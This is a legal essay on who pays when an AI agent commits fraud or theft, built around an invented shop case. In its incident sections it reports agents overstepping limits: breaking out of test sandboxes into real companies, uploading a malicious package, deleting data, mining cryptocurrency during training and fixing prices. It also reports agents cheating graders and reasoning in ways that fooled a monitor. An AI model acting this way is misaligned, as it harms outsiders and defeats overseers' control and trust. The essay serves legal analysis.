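# Liability when an AI agent commits fraud or theft for its own ends, and how responsibility divides among developers, fine-tuners and users

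## The parties behind an AI agent and the ways a victim can claim

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that plans and carries out a series of actions, such as making payments or sending messages, to reach a goal. An agent can send an email itself, whereas a chatbot only drafts it and leaves a person to decide whether to send it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) compares language models to copilots and agents to autopilots. Companies now offer agents that shop, book travel, write software and deal with customers, and some can spend money.

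An AI agent may do things that would be fraud or theft if a person did them. The victim may be a stranger who never dealt with whoever built or used the agent, and a court then has to decide who, if anyone, must compensate the victim. Under long-settled, judge-made rules for human wrongdoers, an employer generally pays for wrongs that employees commit in doing their jobs, while an employee who cheats a stranger purely for private gain usually pays alone. The victim can sue that employee, but nobody can sue an AI agent and it owns nothing, so applying the same rule to agents may leave the victim with no one to recover from. In the United States, most of the relevant rules are common law, which judges build up case by case, and they vary somewhat between states.

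### The shop case

In an invented case, a shop owner tells an AI agent to keep an online shop profitable. The agent applies to a lender in a stranger's name and borrows $90,000. The lender never gets the money back, and the stranger spends $5,000 clearing the record. Nobody told the agent to borrow or to use another person's name, and nobody knew about the loan until afterwards.

In the stock version of the case, the agent spends the loan on goods for the shop. In the compute version, it buys computing capacity to keep itself running. The agent in the compute version acts for its own ends, which means only that its aim serves no purpose of the person it works for. The term does not imply that the agent is conscious.

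An agent that buys stock is serving the shop, as an overzealous employee might, while one that buys computing capacity is arguably serving only itself. A court that applied the employer's rule to AI agents could therefore make the shop owner pay in the first case but not the second.

The instruction in the case is ordinary. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, and asks whether such an order carries unspoken limits. The AI executive Mustafa Suleyman proposed this task as a test in 2023. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) imagines a case very close to the standard one, in which a model defrauds an innocent person to keep its user's online business profitable.

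### From training to use

Up to four parties are connected to the loan through the AI agent. A developer trains the model, a fine-tuner adapts it with further training, a deployer offers it as a service, and a user gives it a task.

The developer starts with a vast collection of text, much of it from the internet, and a model whose weights, the numbers inside it, are more or less random. A training program repeatedly gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of what follows with the real continuation, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Later rounds of training reward helpful answers and correct solutions. The developer knows what went into the training data, sees the results of the tests it chooses to run, and can retrain the model if it dislikes them. It cannot tell from the weights how the model will behave because, as Ramakrishnan explains, modern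 models are largely opaque to human understanding. It also does not know at this stage that there will ever be a shop.

A fine-tuner trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, such as bookkeeping tasks or customer complaints. The fine-tuner knows these examples and can test the result, but may know little about the original training. Fine-tuning can make a model safer or more dangerous. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes how developers use it to make a raw model follow instructions and avoid harmful responses. Someone else can use it to remove those safeguards.

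The deployer supplies the software that lets the model act, such as a browser, a memory and a connection to a payment account. It also writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any task. A deployer may be unable to change the model's weights, but it has other important controls against loan fraud. It can cap spending, withhold the payment tool, require a person to approve any borrowing, and log each step.

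The user typically sees the least. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes the kind of arrangement the shop owner has as one in which the human controls the "what" and the agent controls the "how". An agent told to book the cheapest flight to a conference may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the card details and finish the booking with no further human input. The shop owner chose the goal and gave the agent access to the shop's accounts, but borrowing in a stranger's name was part of the "how". The owner can also read the agent's reports and switch it off.

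One company can fill more than one of these roles. OpenAI was both developer and deployer when it released Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, in January 2025. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues expected in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (2024) that the chain would typically be longer at first, with many intermediary firms building agents on models from a handful of developers.

How much a developer can do after release depends on how it releases the model. If customers reach the model through the developer's servers, they send inputs and receive outputs but never hold the weights. Even a fine-tuner works on a derivative copy that the developer can withdraw. The developer can also watch for suspicious patterns of use, verify users' identities, correct a model that misbehaves and cut off customers. Ramakrishnan regards these protections as imperfect but substantial.

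A developer that releases a model's weights openly gives up nearly all of this. Anyone can download, copy and alter the weights, and the developer can't monitor the copies or recall them. There are still good reasons to release weights, one being that outside researchers can examine the model's inner workings for safety problems. But open release also makes a victim's claim harder to prove. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer's servers can log how people use a model, whereas the victims of a cyberattack may struggle to show that the attacker used a particular open model. A defrauded lender would face the same difficulty.

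*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) describes current tort law on AI as resting on how far the user controls the output and how far the developer can foresee the system's uses and harms. Courts can generally assign responsibility coherently when at least one of these is high. Both look low in the shop case, because the owner did not choose the agent's steps and the developer could foresee at most that some agent might defraud somebody.

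### What a claimant must show

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order compensation. The same act can be both a tort and a crime, but the state prosecutes crimes to punish, whereas the victim brings a tort claim to recover money. Broadly, the claimant has to show that, more likely than not, the defendant is answerable for a wrong the law recognises and the wrong caused a kind of loss that the tort covers. Contract law offers the lender little here, because the stranger never agreed to the loan and the agent did not present itself as acting for the shop.

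Deceit, an intentional tort, best fits the lender's case. It requires a false statement by someone who knows it is false, or does not care whether it is true, and who intends the claimant to act on it. The claimant must then have acted on it and suffered a loss as a result. Deceit is useful to a lender because it covers purely financial losses, but finding a defendant is difficult. Neither the shop owner nor any of the firms told the lender anything. The agent made the false statement, and unless somebody ordered the fraud, no human had the necessary knowledge. The stranger, who did not rely on the statement, would need a different claim.

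Negligence is liability for foreseeable harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, where the defendant owed a duty of care. It doesn't require dishonesty. The developer may have tested the agent too little, or the deployer may have let it take out loans without anyone's approval. Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only sort of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. Even so, both victims would struggle to establish a duty of care, because they have suffered pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to their person or property. US courts recognise a duty to avoid causing such loss only in narrow circumstances. English courts look for a special relationship in which one party has assumed responsibility to the other, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement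 on liability* (2026), a law firm's summary. The lender had no such relationship with the developer, the fine-tuner, the deployer or the shop owner.

Weil and colleagues write that when a system's goals conflict with its user's, any liability will generally tend to fall on developers and providers. For a purely financial loss, there may be no liability at all. The American Law Institute, the private body whose Restatements summarise US common law for judges, is unlikely to offer guidance on such losses soon. Its AI project concentrates on bodily injury and property damage, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

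Product liability makes commercial sellers liable for injuries caused by defects in a product's design, manufacture or warnings. A claimant can often succeed without proving carelessness, although US courts judge many design defects by a test close to negligence. Whether software counts as a product is unsettled in the United States. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida held, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that a chatbot was a product. That ruling would not help the lender, because the standard US formulation covers only harm to persons or property. The English statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, covers only death, personal injury and property damage, and HSF Kramer reports that it probably does not cover AI systems that are not part of a tangible product.

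Strict liability does not depend on proof of carelessness. Outside product cases, US courts apply it mainly to abnormally dangerous activities, which Weil and colleagues define as unusual activities that carry a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care. Blasting with explosives is the textbook example. A court would have to stretch the category considerably to include running a shop with an AI agent. Some scholars would go further and adopt activity-based liability, which would make those who build and run such agents pay for the harm characteristic of that activity. In English law, by contrast, an accidental loss generally stays with whoever suffered it unless someone was negligent or a contract provides otherwise.

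### Principals, agents and legal persons

The two remaining routes come from the law of human agents. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an American Law Institute summary, defines agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. An agent who finds the widgets for $9,000, bills the principal for $10,000 and keeps the difference has broken a duty of loyalty.

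In that example the principal is the victim. If the buyer instead cheats the seller by paying for the widgets with a stolen card, the seller has two possible defendants.

One possible claim is against the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts, through vicarious liability. This is liability for someone else's wrong without proof of one's own fault, and the standard case is an employer's liability for an employee. The seller would have to show that the buyer committed a tort within the scope of employment, the range of an employee's conduct for which the employer is liable. Several scholars have proposed treating AI agents like employees, with the user or the developer as the employer. Ramakrishnan doubts that this could reach a developer who has released a model's weights, because the model no longer acts on the developer's behalf once other people have it. A claim against the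 shop owner avoids that objection but may produce little money. Weil and colleagues warn that people who misuse AI may be judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay the damages a court awards, and the same could be true of a small shop facing a $95,000 bill.

The seller can also sue the buyer if the buyer is a human agent, because human agents are personally liable for their own frauds. They can also go to prison for them. The seller cannot sue an AI agent, because a defendant must have legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and owe duties in its own name. Companies have legal personality although they are not human, but no legal system treats an AI system as a person that can be sued.

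The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (2026) is unusually explicit on this point. It is a non-binding statement by a government-backed group of lawyers, and it covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. As Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises it, an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot itself be liable. The taskforce also concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because one party can be vicariously liable only for a wrong by another legal person. If that is right, the lender's vicarious liability claim fails in England in both versions of the case, whatever the agent bought.

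*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which discusses Indian law, adds that a language model cannot consent to an agency relationship either. An AI agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense, but the work predicts that courts will treat it as the deployer's instrument and hold the deployer bound by its actions. California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading the system's autonomy as a defence in itself. The lender must still prove an ordinary ground of liability against a person or company.

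## What agents have done beyond their instructions, and whether they can intend it

The shop case is fictional, but AI agents have already harmed strangers in ways nobody asked for. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) warned that as agents improve, they will become more capable of acts that would be illegal if humans performed them. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' computer systems. But nearly all of these agents were still pursuing their assigned tasks, like the agent that borrows money to buy stock for the shop. There are very few reports of agents taking resources for their own ends.

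### Break-ins during security tests

Developers test how well their models can attack computer systems, partly to decide what safeguards a release needs. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The target is supposed to be part of the exercise, and the model runs without some of the safeguards that released products have.

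In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of this kind broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, but the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. They got around both restrictions, shared their findings on an improvised message board and searched other companies' systems for answers. About 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board were among the 198 unsolved ones.

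At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on dozens of servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some also copied private test data into a public dataset. None of this improved their scores. Most of the agents had already found the right flag by cheating, but they had read online that the grader would also check how they got it, which OpenAI's grader did not do.

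Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed some training runs. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

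In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four break-ins during capture-the-flag tests. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and no human stepped in.

The assessment treats the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 as the most worrying. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Before it could upload anything, it had needed an email address, and registering one required a phone number. To pay for the number, it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider.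 None of the break-ins came closer to the theft of money, and the model sought the money only to continue the exercise.

During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic notified everyone affected, gave the independent evaluator METR wide access to investigate, and added new tests. In a simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

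Meta and Google had similar trouble with tests that the cybersecurity firm Irregular ran for them. In May 2026, Google's Gemini entered three real companies' systems during an exercise about a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that it retrieved no information. Google contacted the companies, and Irregular changed its testing process. The break-ins became public only in September, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported them.

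Meta's model exploited a weakness in an outside company's service. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report that the model also altered the company's internal environment. Irregular attributed this to the same fault as in Anthropic's tests and denied that the model had escaped from a secure environment. But in a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) pointed to the risks of running unreleased models with reduced safeguards, even just for testing.

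Misconfiguration cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

These incidents are weak evidence about how often an agent running a shop would commit fraud. In the tests, somebody had told the model to attack something and had removed safeguards. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It searched roughly 481 million transcripts, many from training and from tests unrelated to security, and found no further case as serious as the four. The incidents do show that a capable agent can notice a legal or ethical problem and carry on. One of the agents attacking Hugging Face wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized", and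 observed that the platform had nothing to do with its task, but ended the thought with "Yet goal solution."

### Harm in ordinary business tasks

Agents have also caused trouble without any instruction to attack. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted a live database belonging to the company PocketOS, erasing three months of customer data in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that commentators online blamed Crane. They disagreed about how to divide blame among a developer, a deployer and a user, much as people would in the shop case. But neither the agent nor anyone else gained from the deletion, so it looks more like an accident than a theft.

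In a closer parallel to the shop, Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices in a test where it ran a simulated business, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. Price-fixing makes money for the business at the expense of outsiders, as a fraudulent loan for stock would. Anthropic treats the model's reasoning as a milder form of the biased reasoning it found in the break-ins.

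### Resources that nobody asked for

An agent can break its instructions and still be serving its principal. To tell whether it has acted for its own ends, one can ask what the unauthorised act was for. If the act only makes sense as a step towards the assigned task, the agent has gone too far in pursuing that task. Mythos 5's search for money is an example, because the money was for a phone number to continue the exercise. If the act serves neither the task nor any other purpose of the principal, the agent has acted for its own ends.

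The clearest example is ROME, an agent that a team using Alibaba's cloud service trained to write software. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes how a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including signs of cryptocurrency mining, during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts at a task. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. But the alerts kept returning, and the team's training records showed that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

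ROME diverted some of the team's processors to mining cryptocurrency. In another episode, it opened a connection to an outside address that could have let someone bypass the team's controls. Neither action was requested in the prompts or needed for the tasks. The team bore the harm itself, in lost computing time, higher costs and possible legal trouble. In response, it built a collection of safety examples and used them in later training.

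ROME is good evidence that an agent can acquire resources that nobody wants it to have, but much weaker evidence that an agent would do so to keep itself running. The team calls the mining an "instrumental side effect" of training and doesn't say in its account how much the agent mined or what the proceeds were for. Diverting processors to earn cryptocurrency might have been part of a longer plan, or a habit that training had reinforced by accident. The difference may not matter much for liability, since "own ends" requires only that the activity served no purpose of the principal.

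The Hugging Face incident includes a borderline case. Some of the agents stopped reasoning about their own tests and began gathering access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. One wrote that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Nobody had asked them to do this, but it could still have helped other agents finish their tests. Anthropic, by contrast, found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in any of its four incidents.

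That makes one clear case of unrequested acquisition and one borderline case, and no agent cheated a stranger out of money in either. Whether a case counts also depends on how one describes the principal's purpose. OpenAI told its agents to find flags, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to find them. But OpenAI ran the test to learn what its models could do, and an agent that steals the answers defeats that purpose. The same is true of the shop case. An agent that has stopped running cannot manage a shop, so the lender might say that buying computing capacity served the owner. The compute version assumes that the shop gets nothing from the extra capacity, which a real lender would have good reason to dispute.

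### Whether an agent can intend to deceive

A claim in deceit depends on what the speaker knew and intended, not on what they wanted the money for. A person who lies to a lender commits the same wrong whether they spend the loan on their employer's business or on a holiday. Legal scholars disagree about whether an AI agent can intend anything.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that AI agents at the time had no intentions in the human sense. They worry that if liability depends on intention, people could escape it by using a program in place of a person, and they propose two remedies. A court could presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or the court could ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably, even where the law would require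 proof of knowledge or purpose against a human wrongdoer.

Ayres and Balkin think the best reason for the law to consider a person's state of mind is to protect human liberty. Programs have no liberty to protect, which is the argument for treating them more strictly than people. For example, a public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Without that rule, people might keep quiet about the powerful for fear of making an honest mistake. Fear of a lawsuit won't silence a program, so it doesn't need the same protection.

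Ramakrishnan sees no good reason to doubt that AI systems can have intentions. On this view, an agent can have an intention in the relevant sense if it can pursue ends in service of its goals, whether or not it is conscious. Ramakrishnan finds artificial negligence much harder to make sense of than fraud. Fraud has a recognisable structure of ends and means, whereas a model may produce an answer, such as a medical diagnosis, without any intelligible process of weighing risks.

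In an example Ramakrishnan uses to discuss the limits of negligence law, a famous stock trader's parrot escapes and starts to say seemingly intelligent things about the markets. A listener buys shares because of what the parrot says and loses money. The parrot was not trying to get anyone to buy shares. An agent applying for a loan is different if it chooses its answers because they will get the loan approved, and would choose other answers if the lender asked for something else.

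The incidents of 2026 give Ramakrishnan's view some support. When Mythos 5 could not pay for a phone number, it looked for a free email provider, registered an account there and returned to its attack. It is hard to describe this without talking about ends and means. Ayres and Balkin limited their 2024 claim to the AI of that time, so they could accept this description and still defend their proposals. Their argument about liberty holds even if programs have some kind of intentions.

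Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, take a position between the two. They see intent as a tool the law uses to allocate responsibility, and point out that courts have never had direct access to anyone's mind. Courts infer criminal intent from circumstances, and can convict companies, which have no minds, of crimes. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man who had agreed in writing to sell his farm later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Gervais and Nay would therefore have courts decide, for each legal doctrine separately, when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional.

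They cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that AI systems cannot have intentions because they lack minds. The criticism is only half fair, because Ayres and Balkin would let courts ascribe intentions to programs. The remaining disagreement is over whether a claimant has to prove that the agent had an intention or the law can simply impose one.

The choice of test matters most when an agent makes a mistake. Suppose the agent confused two customer records and put the stranger's name on the application. Under Ramakrishnan's test this would not be fraud, because the agent was not trying to mislead anyone about who was borrowing. A court following Ayres and Balkin's approach might treat the same mix-up as deliberate if it presumed that the agent intended every foreseeable consequence, and the approach would then cover more conduct than the law of deceit does for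 people. Under Gervais and Nay's approach, the result would depend on what purpose the court thought the law of fraud served.

### Proving what an agent knew

Proving that an AI agent knew a statement was false may be harder than proving intention. But unlike a human suspect, an agent often writes out its reasoning as it works. If a lender found a note in the agent's logs that the name on an application was not the owner's, the lender would have better evidence than most fraud victims get.

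Anthropic's experience is a reason not to take such notes at face value. Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic largely accepted this in its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had changed its view, after its researchers restarted the model from various points in the transcript and altered the evidence in front of it. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped.

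The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the history of the task, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude said. The written reasoning also misled an automated monitor, which accepted that the systems were simulated and so would have missed the incident.

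The detail most relevant to a claim in deceit is that Mythos 5, when it saw signs that its situation was real, sometimes noted that its next step would work either way. In a human defendant, this would look much like not caring whether a statement is true, which is enough for deceit. The comparison is inexact because the model was attacking computers, not making statements to a lender. But if an agent wrote that a loan application would go through whether or not the borrower's name was right, it would be hard to argue that the agent was honestly mistaken about the name.

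A claimant could also use experiments like these to rerun the agent's decision with one fact changed, at least if the developer keeps the model and the transcript. Nobody can do this with an employee's decision. The results will still need interpretation. Anthropic's internal research model stopped attacking when it realised that its target was real, but when the researchers reran the episode, it continued attacking on most attempts. A court would have to decide whether to judge the agent by what it did in the original episode or by what it usually does.

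### The fraud claim in the compute version

Ayres and Balkin's approach would spare the lender much of this inquiry. A court would presume that the agent intended the lender to rely on the application and lose money, because both consequences were foreseeable. It is less clear whether the court could also presume that the agent knew the name was false, because the name's falsity is a fact about the application, not a consequence of making it. The legal commentary they cite for ascribing intention has a similar limit, since it concerns people who know that a result is certain or substantially certain and go ahead anyway. A legislature could fill the gap by presuming the necessary mental state.

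Without such a statute, the lender would probably have to use Ayres and Balkin's other remedy and show that the developer, the deployer or the shop owner failed to take reasonable care to prevent fraud. That claim would closely resemble negligence, so the lender might lose the right, available in deceit, to recover purely financial loss. Ayres and Balkin's worked examples are defamation and copyright infringement, so they do not settle whether a claimant excused from proving intent would keep that right.

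On Ramakrishnan's view, intention is easy to establish. The agent wants computing capacity, the loan will pay for it, and the false name will secure the loan. Misleading the lender is a step in the plan, as it would be if the agent wanted stock. The lender would still have to show that the agent knew the name was false or did not care whether it was. The agent's instructions, the records it consulted, its written reasoning and any attempts in the owner's name would be relevant.

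Comparing the agent with a human could make that easier. Ramakrishnan's proposal for negligence law refers to behaviour that would be tortious or criminal if a comparable human engaged in it. Two state statutes on AI safety already use similar language. California's SB 53 covers certain conduct by AI models that would amount to theft or extortion if a human had committed it, and New York's RAISE Act refers to conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Both statutes require developers to adopt safety protocols, and neither definition is a rule about compensating a defrauded lender. But a court could borrow the comparison and ask what a person with the same instructions and records must have known when filling in the same application.

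Even if the lender proves that the agent did everything a human fraudster does, the lender cannot sue the agent. It has to find a person or company that is legally responsible for the agent's fraud. Whether anyone else has to pay may depend on what the agent wanted the money for, even though that made no difference to whether the agent committed fraud.

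## The scope limit on an employer's liability for an agent's wrongs

An employer is normally liable when a delivery driver knocks someone down on the way to a customer, but not when the driver has taken the van away for the weekend, because only the first accident falls within the scope of employment. If courts treated AI agents like employees, whether the lender in the shop case could recover its $90,000 from the shop owner would depend largely on whether the agent had acted within that scope.

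Section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency is a leading modern statement of the rule (American Law Institute, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006). According to Employer-Employee Law's *Section 24 Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2008), it consolidated numerous similar but not identical sections of the previous edition. Restatements bind courts only once the courts adopt them. The Arizona Supreme Court adopted section 7.07 in *Engler v. Gulf Interstate*.

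Taken literally, section 7.07 can't apply to an AI agent, because the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons who both agree to it. Scholars who want to extend vicarious liability to AI want courts or legislatures to set that definition aside and treat the agent as an employee who has committed deceit. The lender would still have to satisfy the rest of the rule.

### Who counts as an employee

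Under section 7.07, an agent counts as an employee if the principal directs, or has the right to direct, how the agent does the work. Pay is irrelevant, so an unpaid volunteer can count, and in principle software could too. Someone who hires an independent contractor specifies a result but leaves the method to the contractor, and is generally not liable for the contractor's torts.

Yao argues that a user who gives an AI agent a broad goal is more like someone hiring a contractor. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He chose the goal, but the agent chose whom to contact and what to offer. Yao would look first to the firms that let the agent commit the money without a spending cap or a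 request for confirmation. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to pay might bear part of the loss.

On this view the shop owner is not an employer in either version of the case, so the question of scope does not arise. But section 7.07 depends on the right to control the work, whether or not the employer uses it. A shop owner may be able to forbid all borrowing, insist on approving each payment or stop the agent halfway through a task. Few contractors would accept that much control. How much control the owner has depends on what the deployer built into the service, so two owners could give the same instruction and only one of them count as an employer.

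### Frolics and detours

An employee acts within the scope of employment when doing assigned work or engaging in other conduct subject to the employer's control, even if the employer did not approve the particular act. For example, an employer is generally liable when a salesperson lies to close a sale, because the salesperson is still doing the job, though dishonestly. Under section 7.07, an act is outside the scope if it belongs to an "independent course of conduct" that the employee does not intend to serve the employer in any way.

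Lawyers often call such a departure a frolic, a word that comes from *Joel v Morison*, an 1834 English case about a servant driving his master's cart. If a driver abandons the day's deliveries to visit a friend in another town, that is a frolic, and the employer is not liable for an accident on that trip. Going a few streets out of the way to buy lunch is only a detour, and the employer remains liable. No fixed distance separates a frolic from a detour, and a jury does not always decide which one occurred. In a judgment reproduced in Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability*, the appellants argued that the question should go to a jury, and the court replied that they had misunderstood both what scope of employment means and which issues are questions of fact.

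Employees who depart from their duties often have mixed motives. In *Rahman v. State*, a Washington case from 2011, a man driving a state car on state business took his wife along without permission, and she was hurt in a crash. The court held that he was within the scope of his employment. It relied on a rule that an employee acting mainly for his own benefit can still be within scope if he is also motivated "to any appreciable extent" to serve the employer. In *Engler*, the employee was working away from home and hit a motorcyclist while driving back from dinner. The employer was not liable because the dinner served none of its purposes and it had no control over his evening.

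In the version of the shop case where the agent wanted stock for the shop, the owner would probably be liable under these rules, because raising money for stock is an ordinary part of keeping a shop profitable. Dishonest methods do not by themselves take an act outside the scope of employment if the employee was using them to do the employer's work. The owner's objection that impersonating a stranger has nothing to do with retail would therefore probably fail.

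In the compute version, the agent tells the same lie to get the same sum, but buys nothing for the shop. If a jury accepts that the agent was not trying to serve the owner, the exclusion applies and the lender recovers nothing by this route. The lender's best reply relies on the wording of *Engler v. Gulf Interstate*, where the court described conduct as outside the scope when it does not further the employer's purposes and is not within the employer's control or right of control. Unlike the employee at dinner, the shop's agent was never off duty. It ran on the owner's account throughout, and the owner could have switched it off at any moment.

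In Ramakrishnan's example, a user sends an agent onto the web to buy party supplies. The agent starts an unrelated interaction with someone and defrauds them. Ramakrishnan thinks a court might plausibly hold the user and the developer vicariously liable if the fraud had been closely related to buying the supplies. Since it wasn't, treating it as within the scope of employment would be a "highly strained and aggressive extension" of the doctrine. The compute version is harder, because one could argue that the agent needed the capacity to keep running the shop.

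### Tests based on risk and connection

Some courts no longer require a motive to serve the employer. The best-known US decision is the Second Circuit's *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States* (1968). A Coast Guard ship was under repair in a floating drydock in Brooklyn when a seaman named Lane came back drunk from shore leave. For no apparent reason, he turned three wheels on the drydock wall about twenty times each, opening valves that let water into the drydock's tanks. The ship slid off its blocks and fell against the wall, and parts of the drydock sank.

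The government argued that it was not liable because Lane had not been trying to serve it, as the earlier Restatement required. Judge Henry Friendly agreed that nobody could find such a purpose, but held the government liable anyway. In an earlier case, a drunken boatswain had hit a sleeping sailor while ordering him to get up and work, and the court had decided that the boatswain might have thought he was acting in the ship's interest. Friendly thought it unrealistic to treat Lane, who was also drunk, so differently. In his view, a business cannot fairly disclaim responsibility for accidents that are characteristic of its activities, and damage by seamen crossing a drydock was a characteristic risk of running a ship. It did not matter that nobody could have foreseen what Lane would do with the wheels.

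Friendly also set limits. The government would not have been liable if Lane had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, because his employment created no special risk there. The same would have been true if he had recognised the drydock's security guard as his wife's lover and shot him, because that quarrel would have been part of his domestic life.

Under this approach the lender has a good claim in the stock version, because an agent with access to payments and an order to make money creates a risk that it will get money dishonestly. The claim is less certain in the compute version, but the agent's interest in computing capacity is not much like an employee's quarrel over a wife's lover, since the agent has no private life outside the shop. The owner could better argue that software trying to keep itself running is no more characteristic of shops than of other businesses. If it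 is characteristic of any business, it is the business of building AI agents. Even that is hard to establish, because ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency during its training, is the only clear case so far of an agent taking resources that served no purpose of its principal. A court could avoid this difficulty by describing the risk more broadly, as the risk that an agent with financial tools will misuse them.

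English courts hold an employer liable for an employee's wrong only if it was so closely connected with what the employee was authorised to do that they can fairly regard it as done in the course of employment. In *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001), the House of Lords held a company liable for a warden's sexual abuse of boys in its boarding house. The abuse served no purpose of the company, but the company had entrusted the boys' care to the warden. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an employee published the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues, which the supermarket had given him to pass to its auditors. The Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not liable, partly because he had been pursuing a personal vendetta.

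The stock version would probably satisfy the English test, because the agent's reason for borrowing was the shop's money-making task. In the compute version, the *Morrison* decision would count against the lender, because there too the employer, a supermarket, gave the wrongdoer the opportunity and he used it for his own reasons. Both answers are hypothetical if the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is right that vicarious liability requires a wrong by a legal person.

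### Fraud with apparent authority

A separate rule makes a principal liable for some frauds that an agent commits entirely for itself. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), Emily Lloyd, a widow, went to a firm of solicitors for advice about her property. The firm's managing clerk got her to sign papers that she thought would let the firm sell her cottages. The papers actually transferred the property to him, and he kept the proceeds. The firm knew nothing about the fraud and gained nothing from it. The House of Lords still held the firm liable, because the firm had put the clerk in a position to deal with clients on its behalf.

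Section 7.08 of the Restatement contains a similar rule for torts that an agent commits while dealing with outsiders in the principal's name, if the agent's apparent authority is part of the tort or helps to hide it. Under the American Law Institute's definition, an agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal did. A firm that seats a clerk in its office to meet clients gives them a reason to trust the clerk. It makes no difference if the clerk is secretly working for himself, since the client has no way of knowing.

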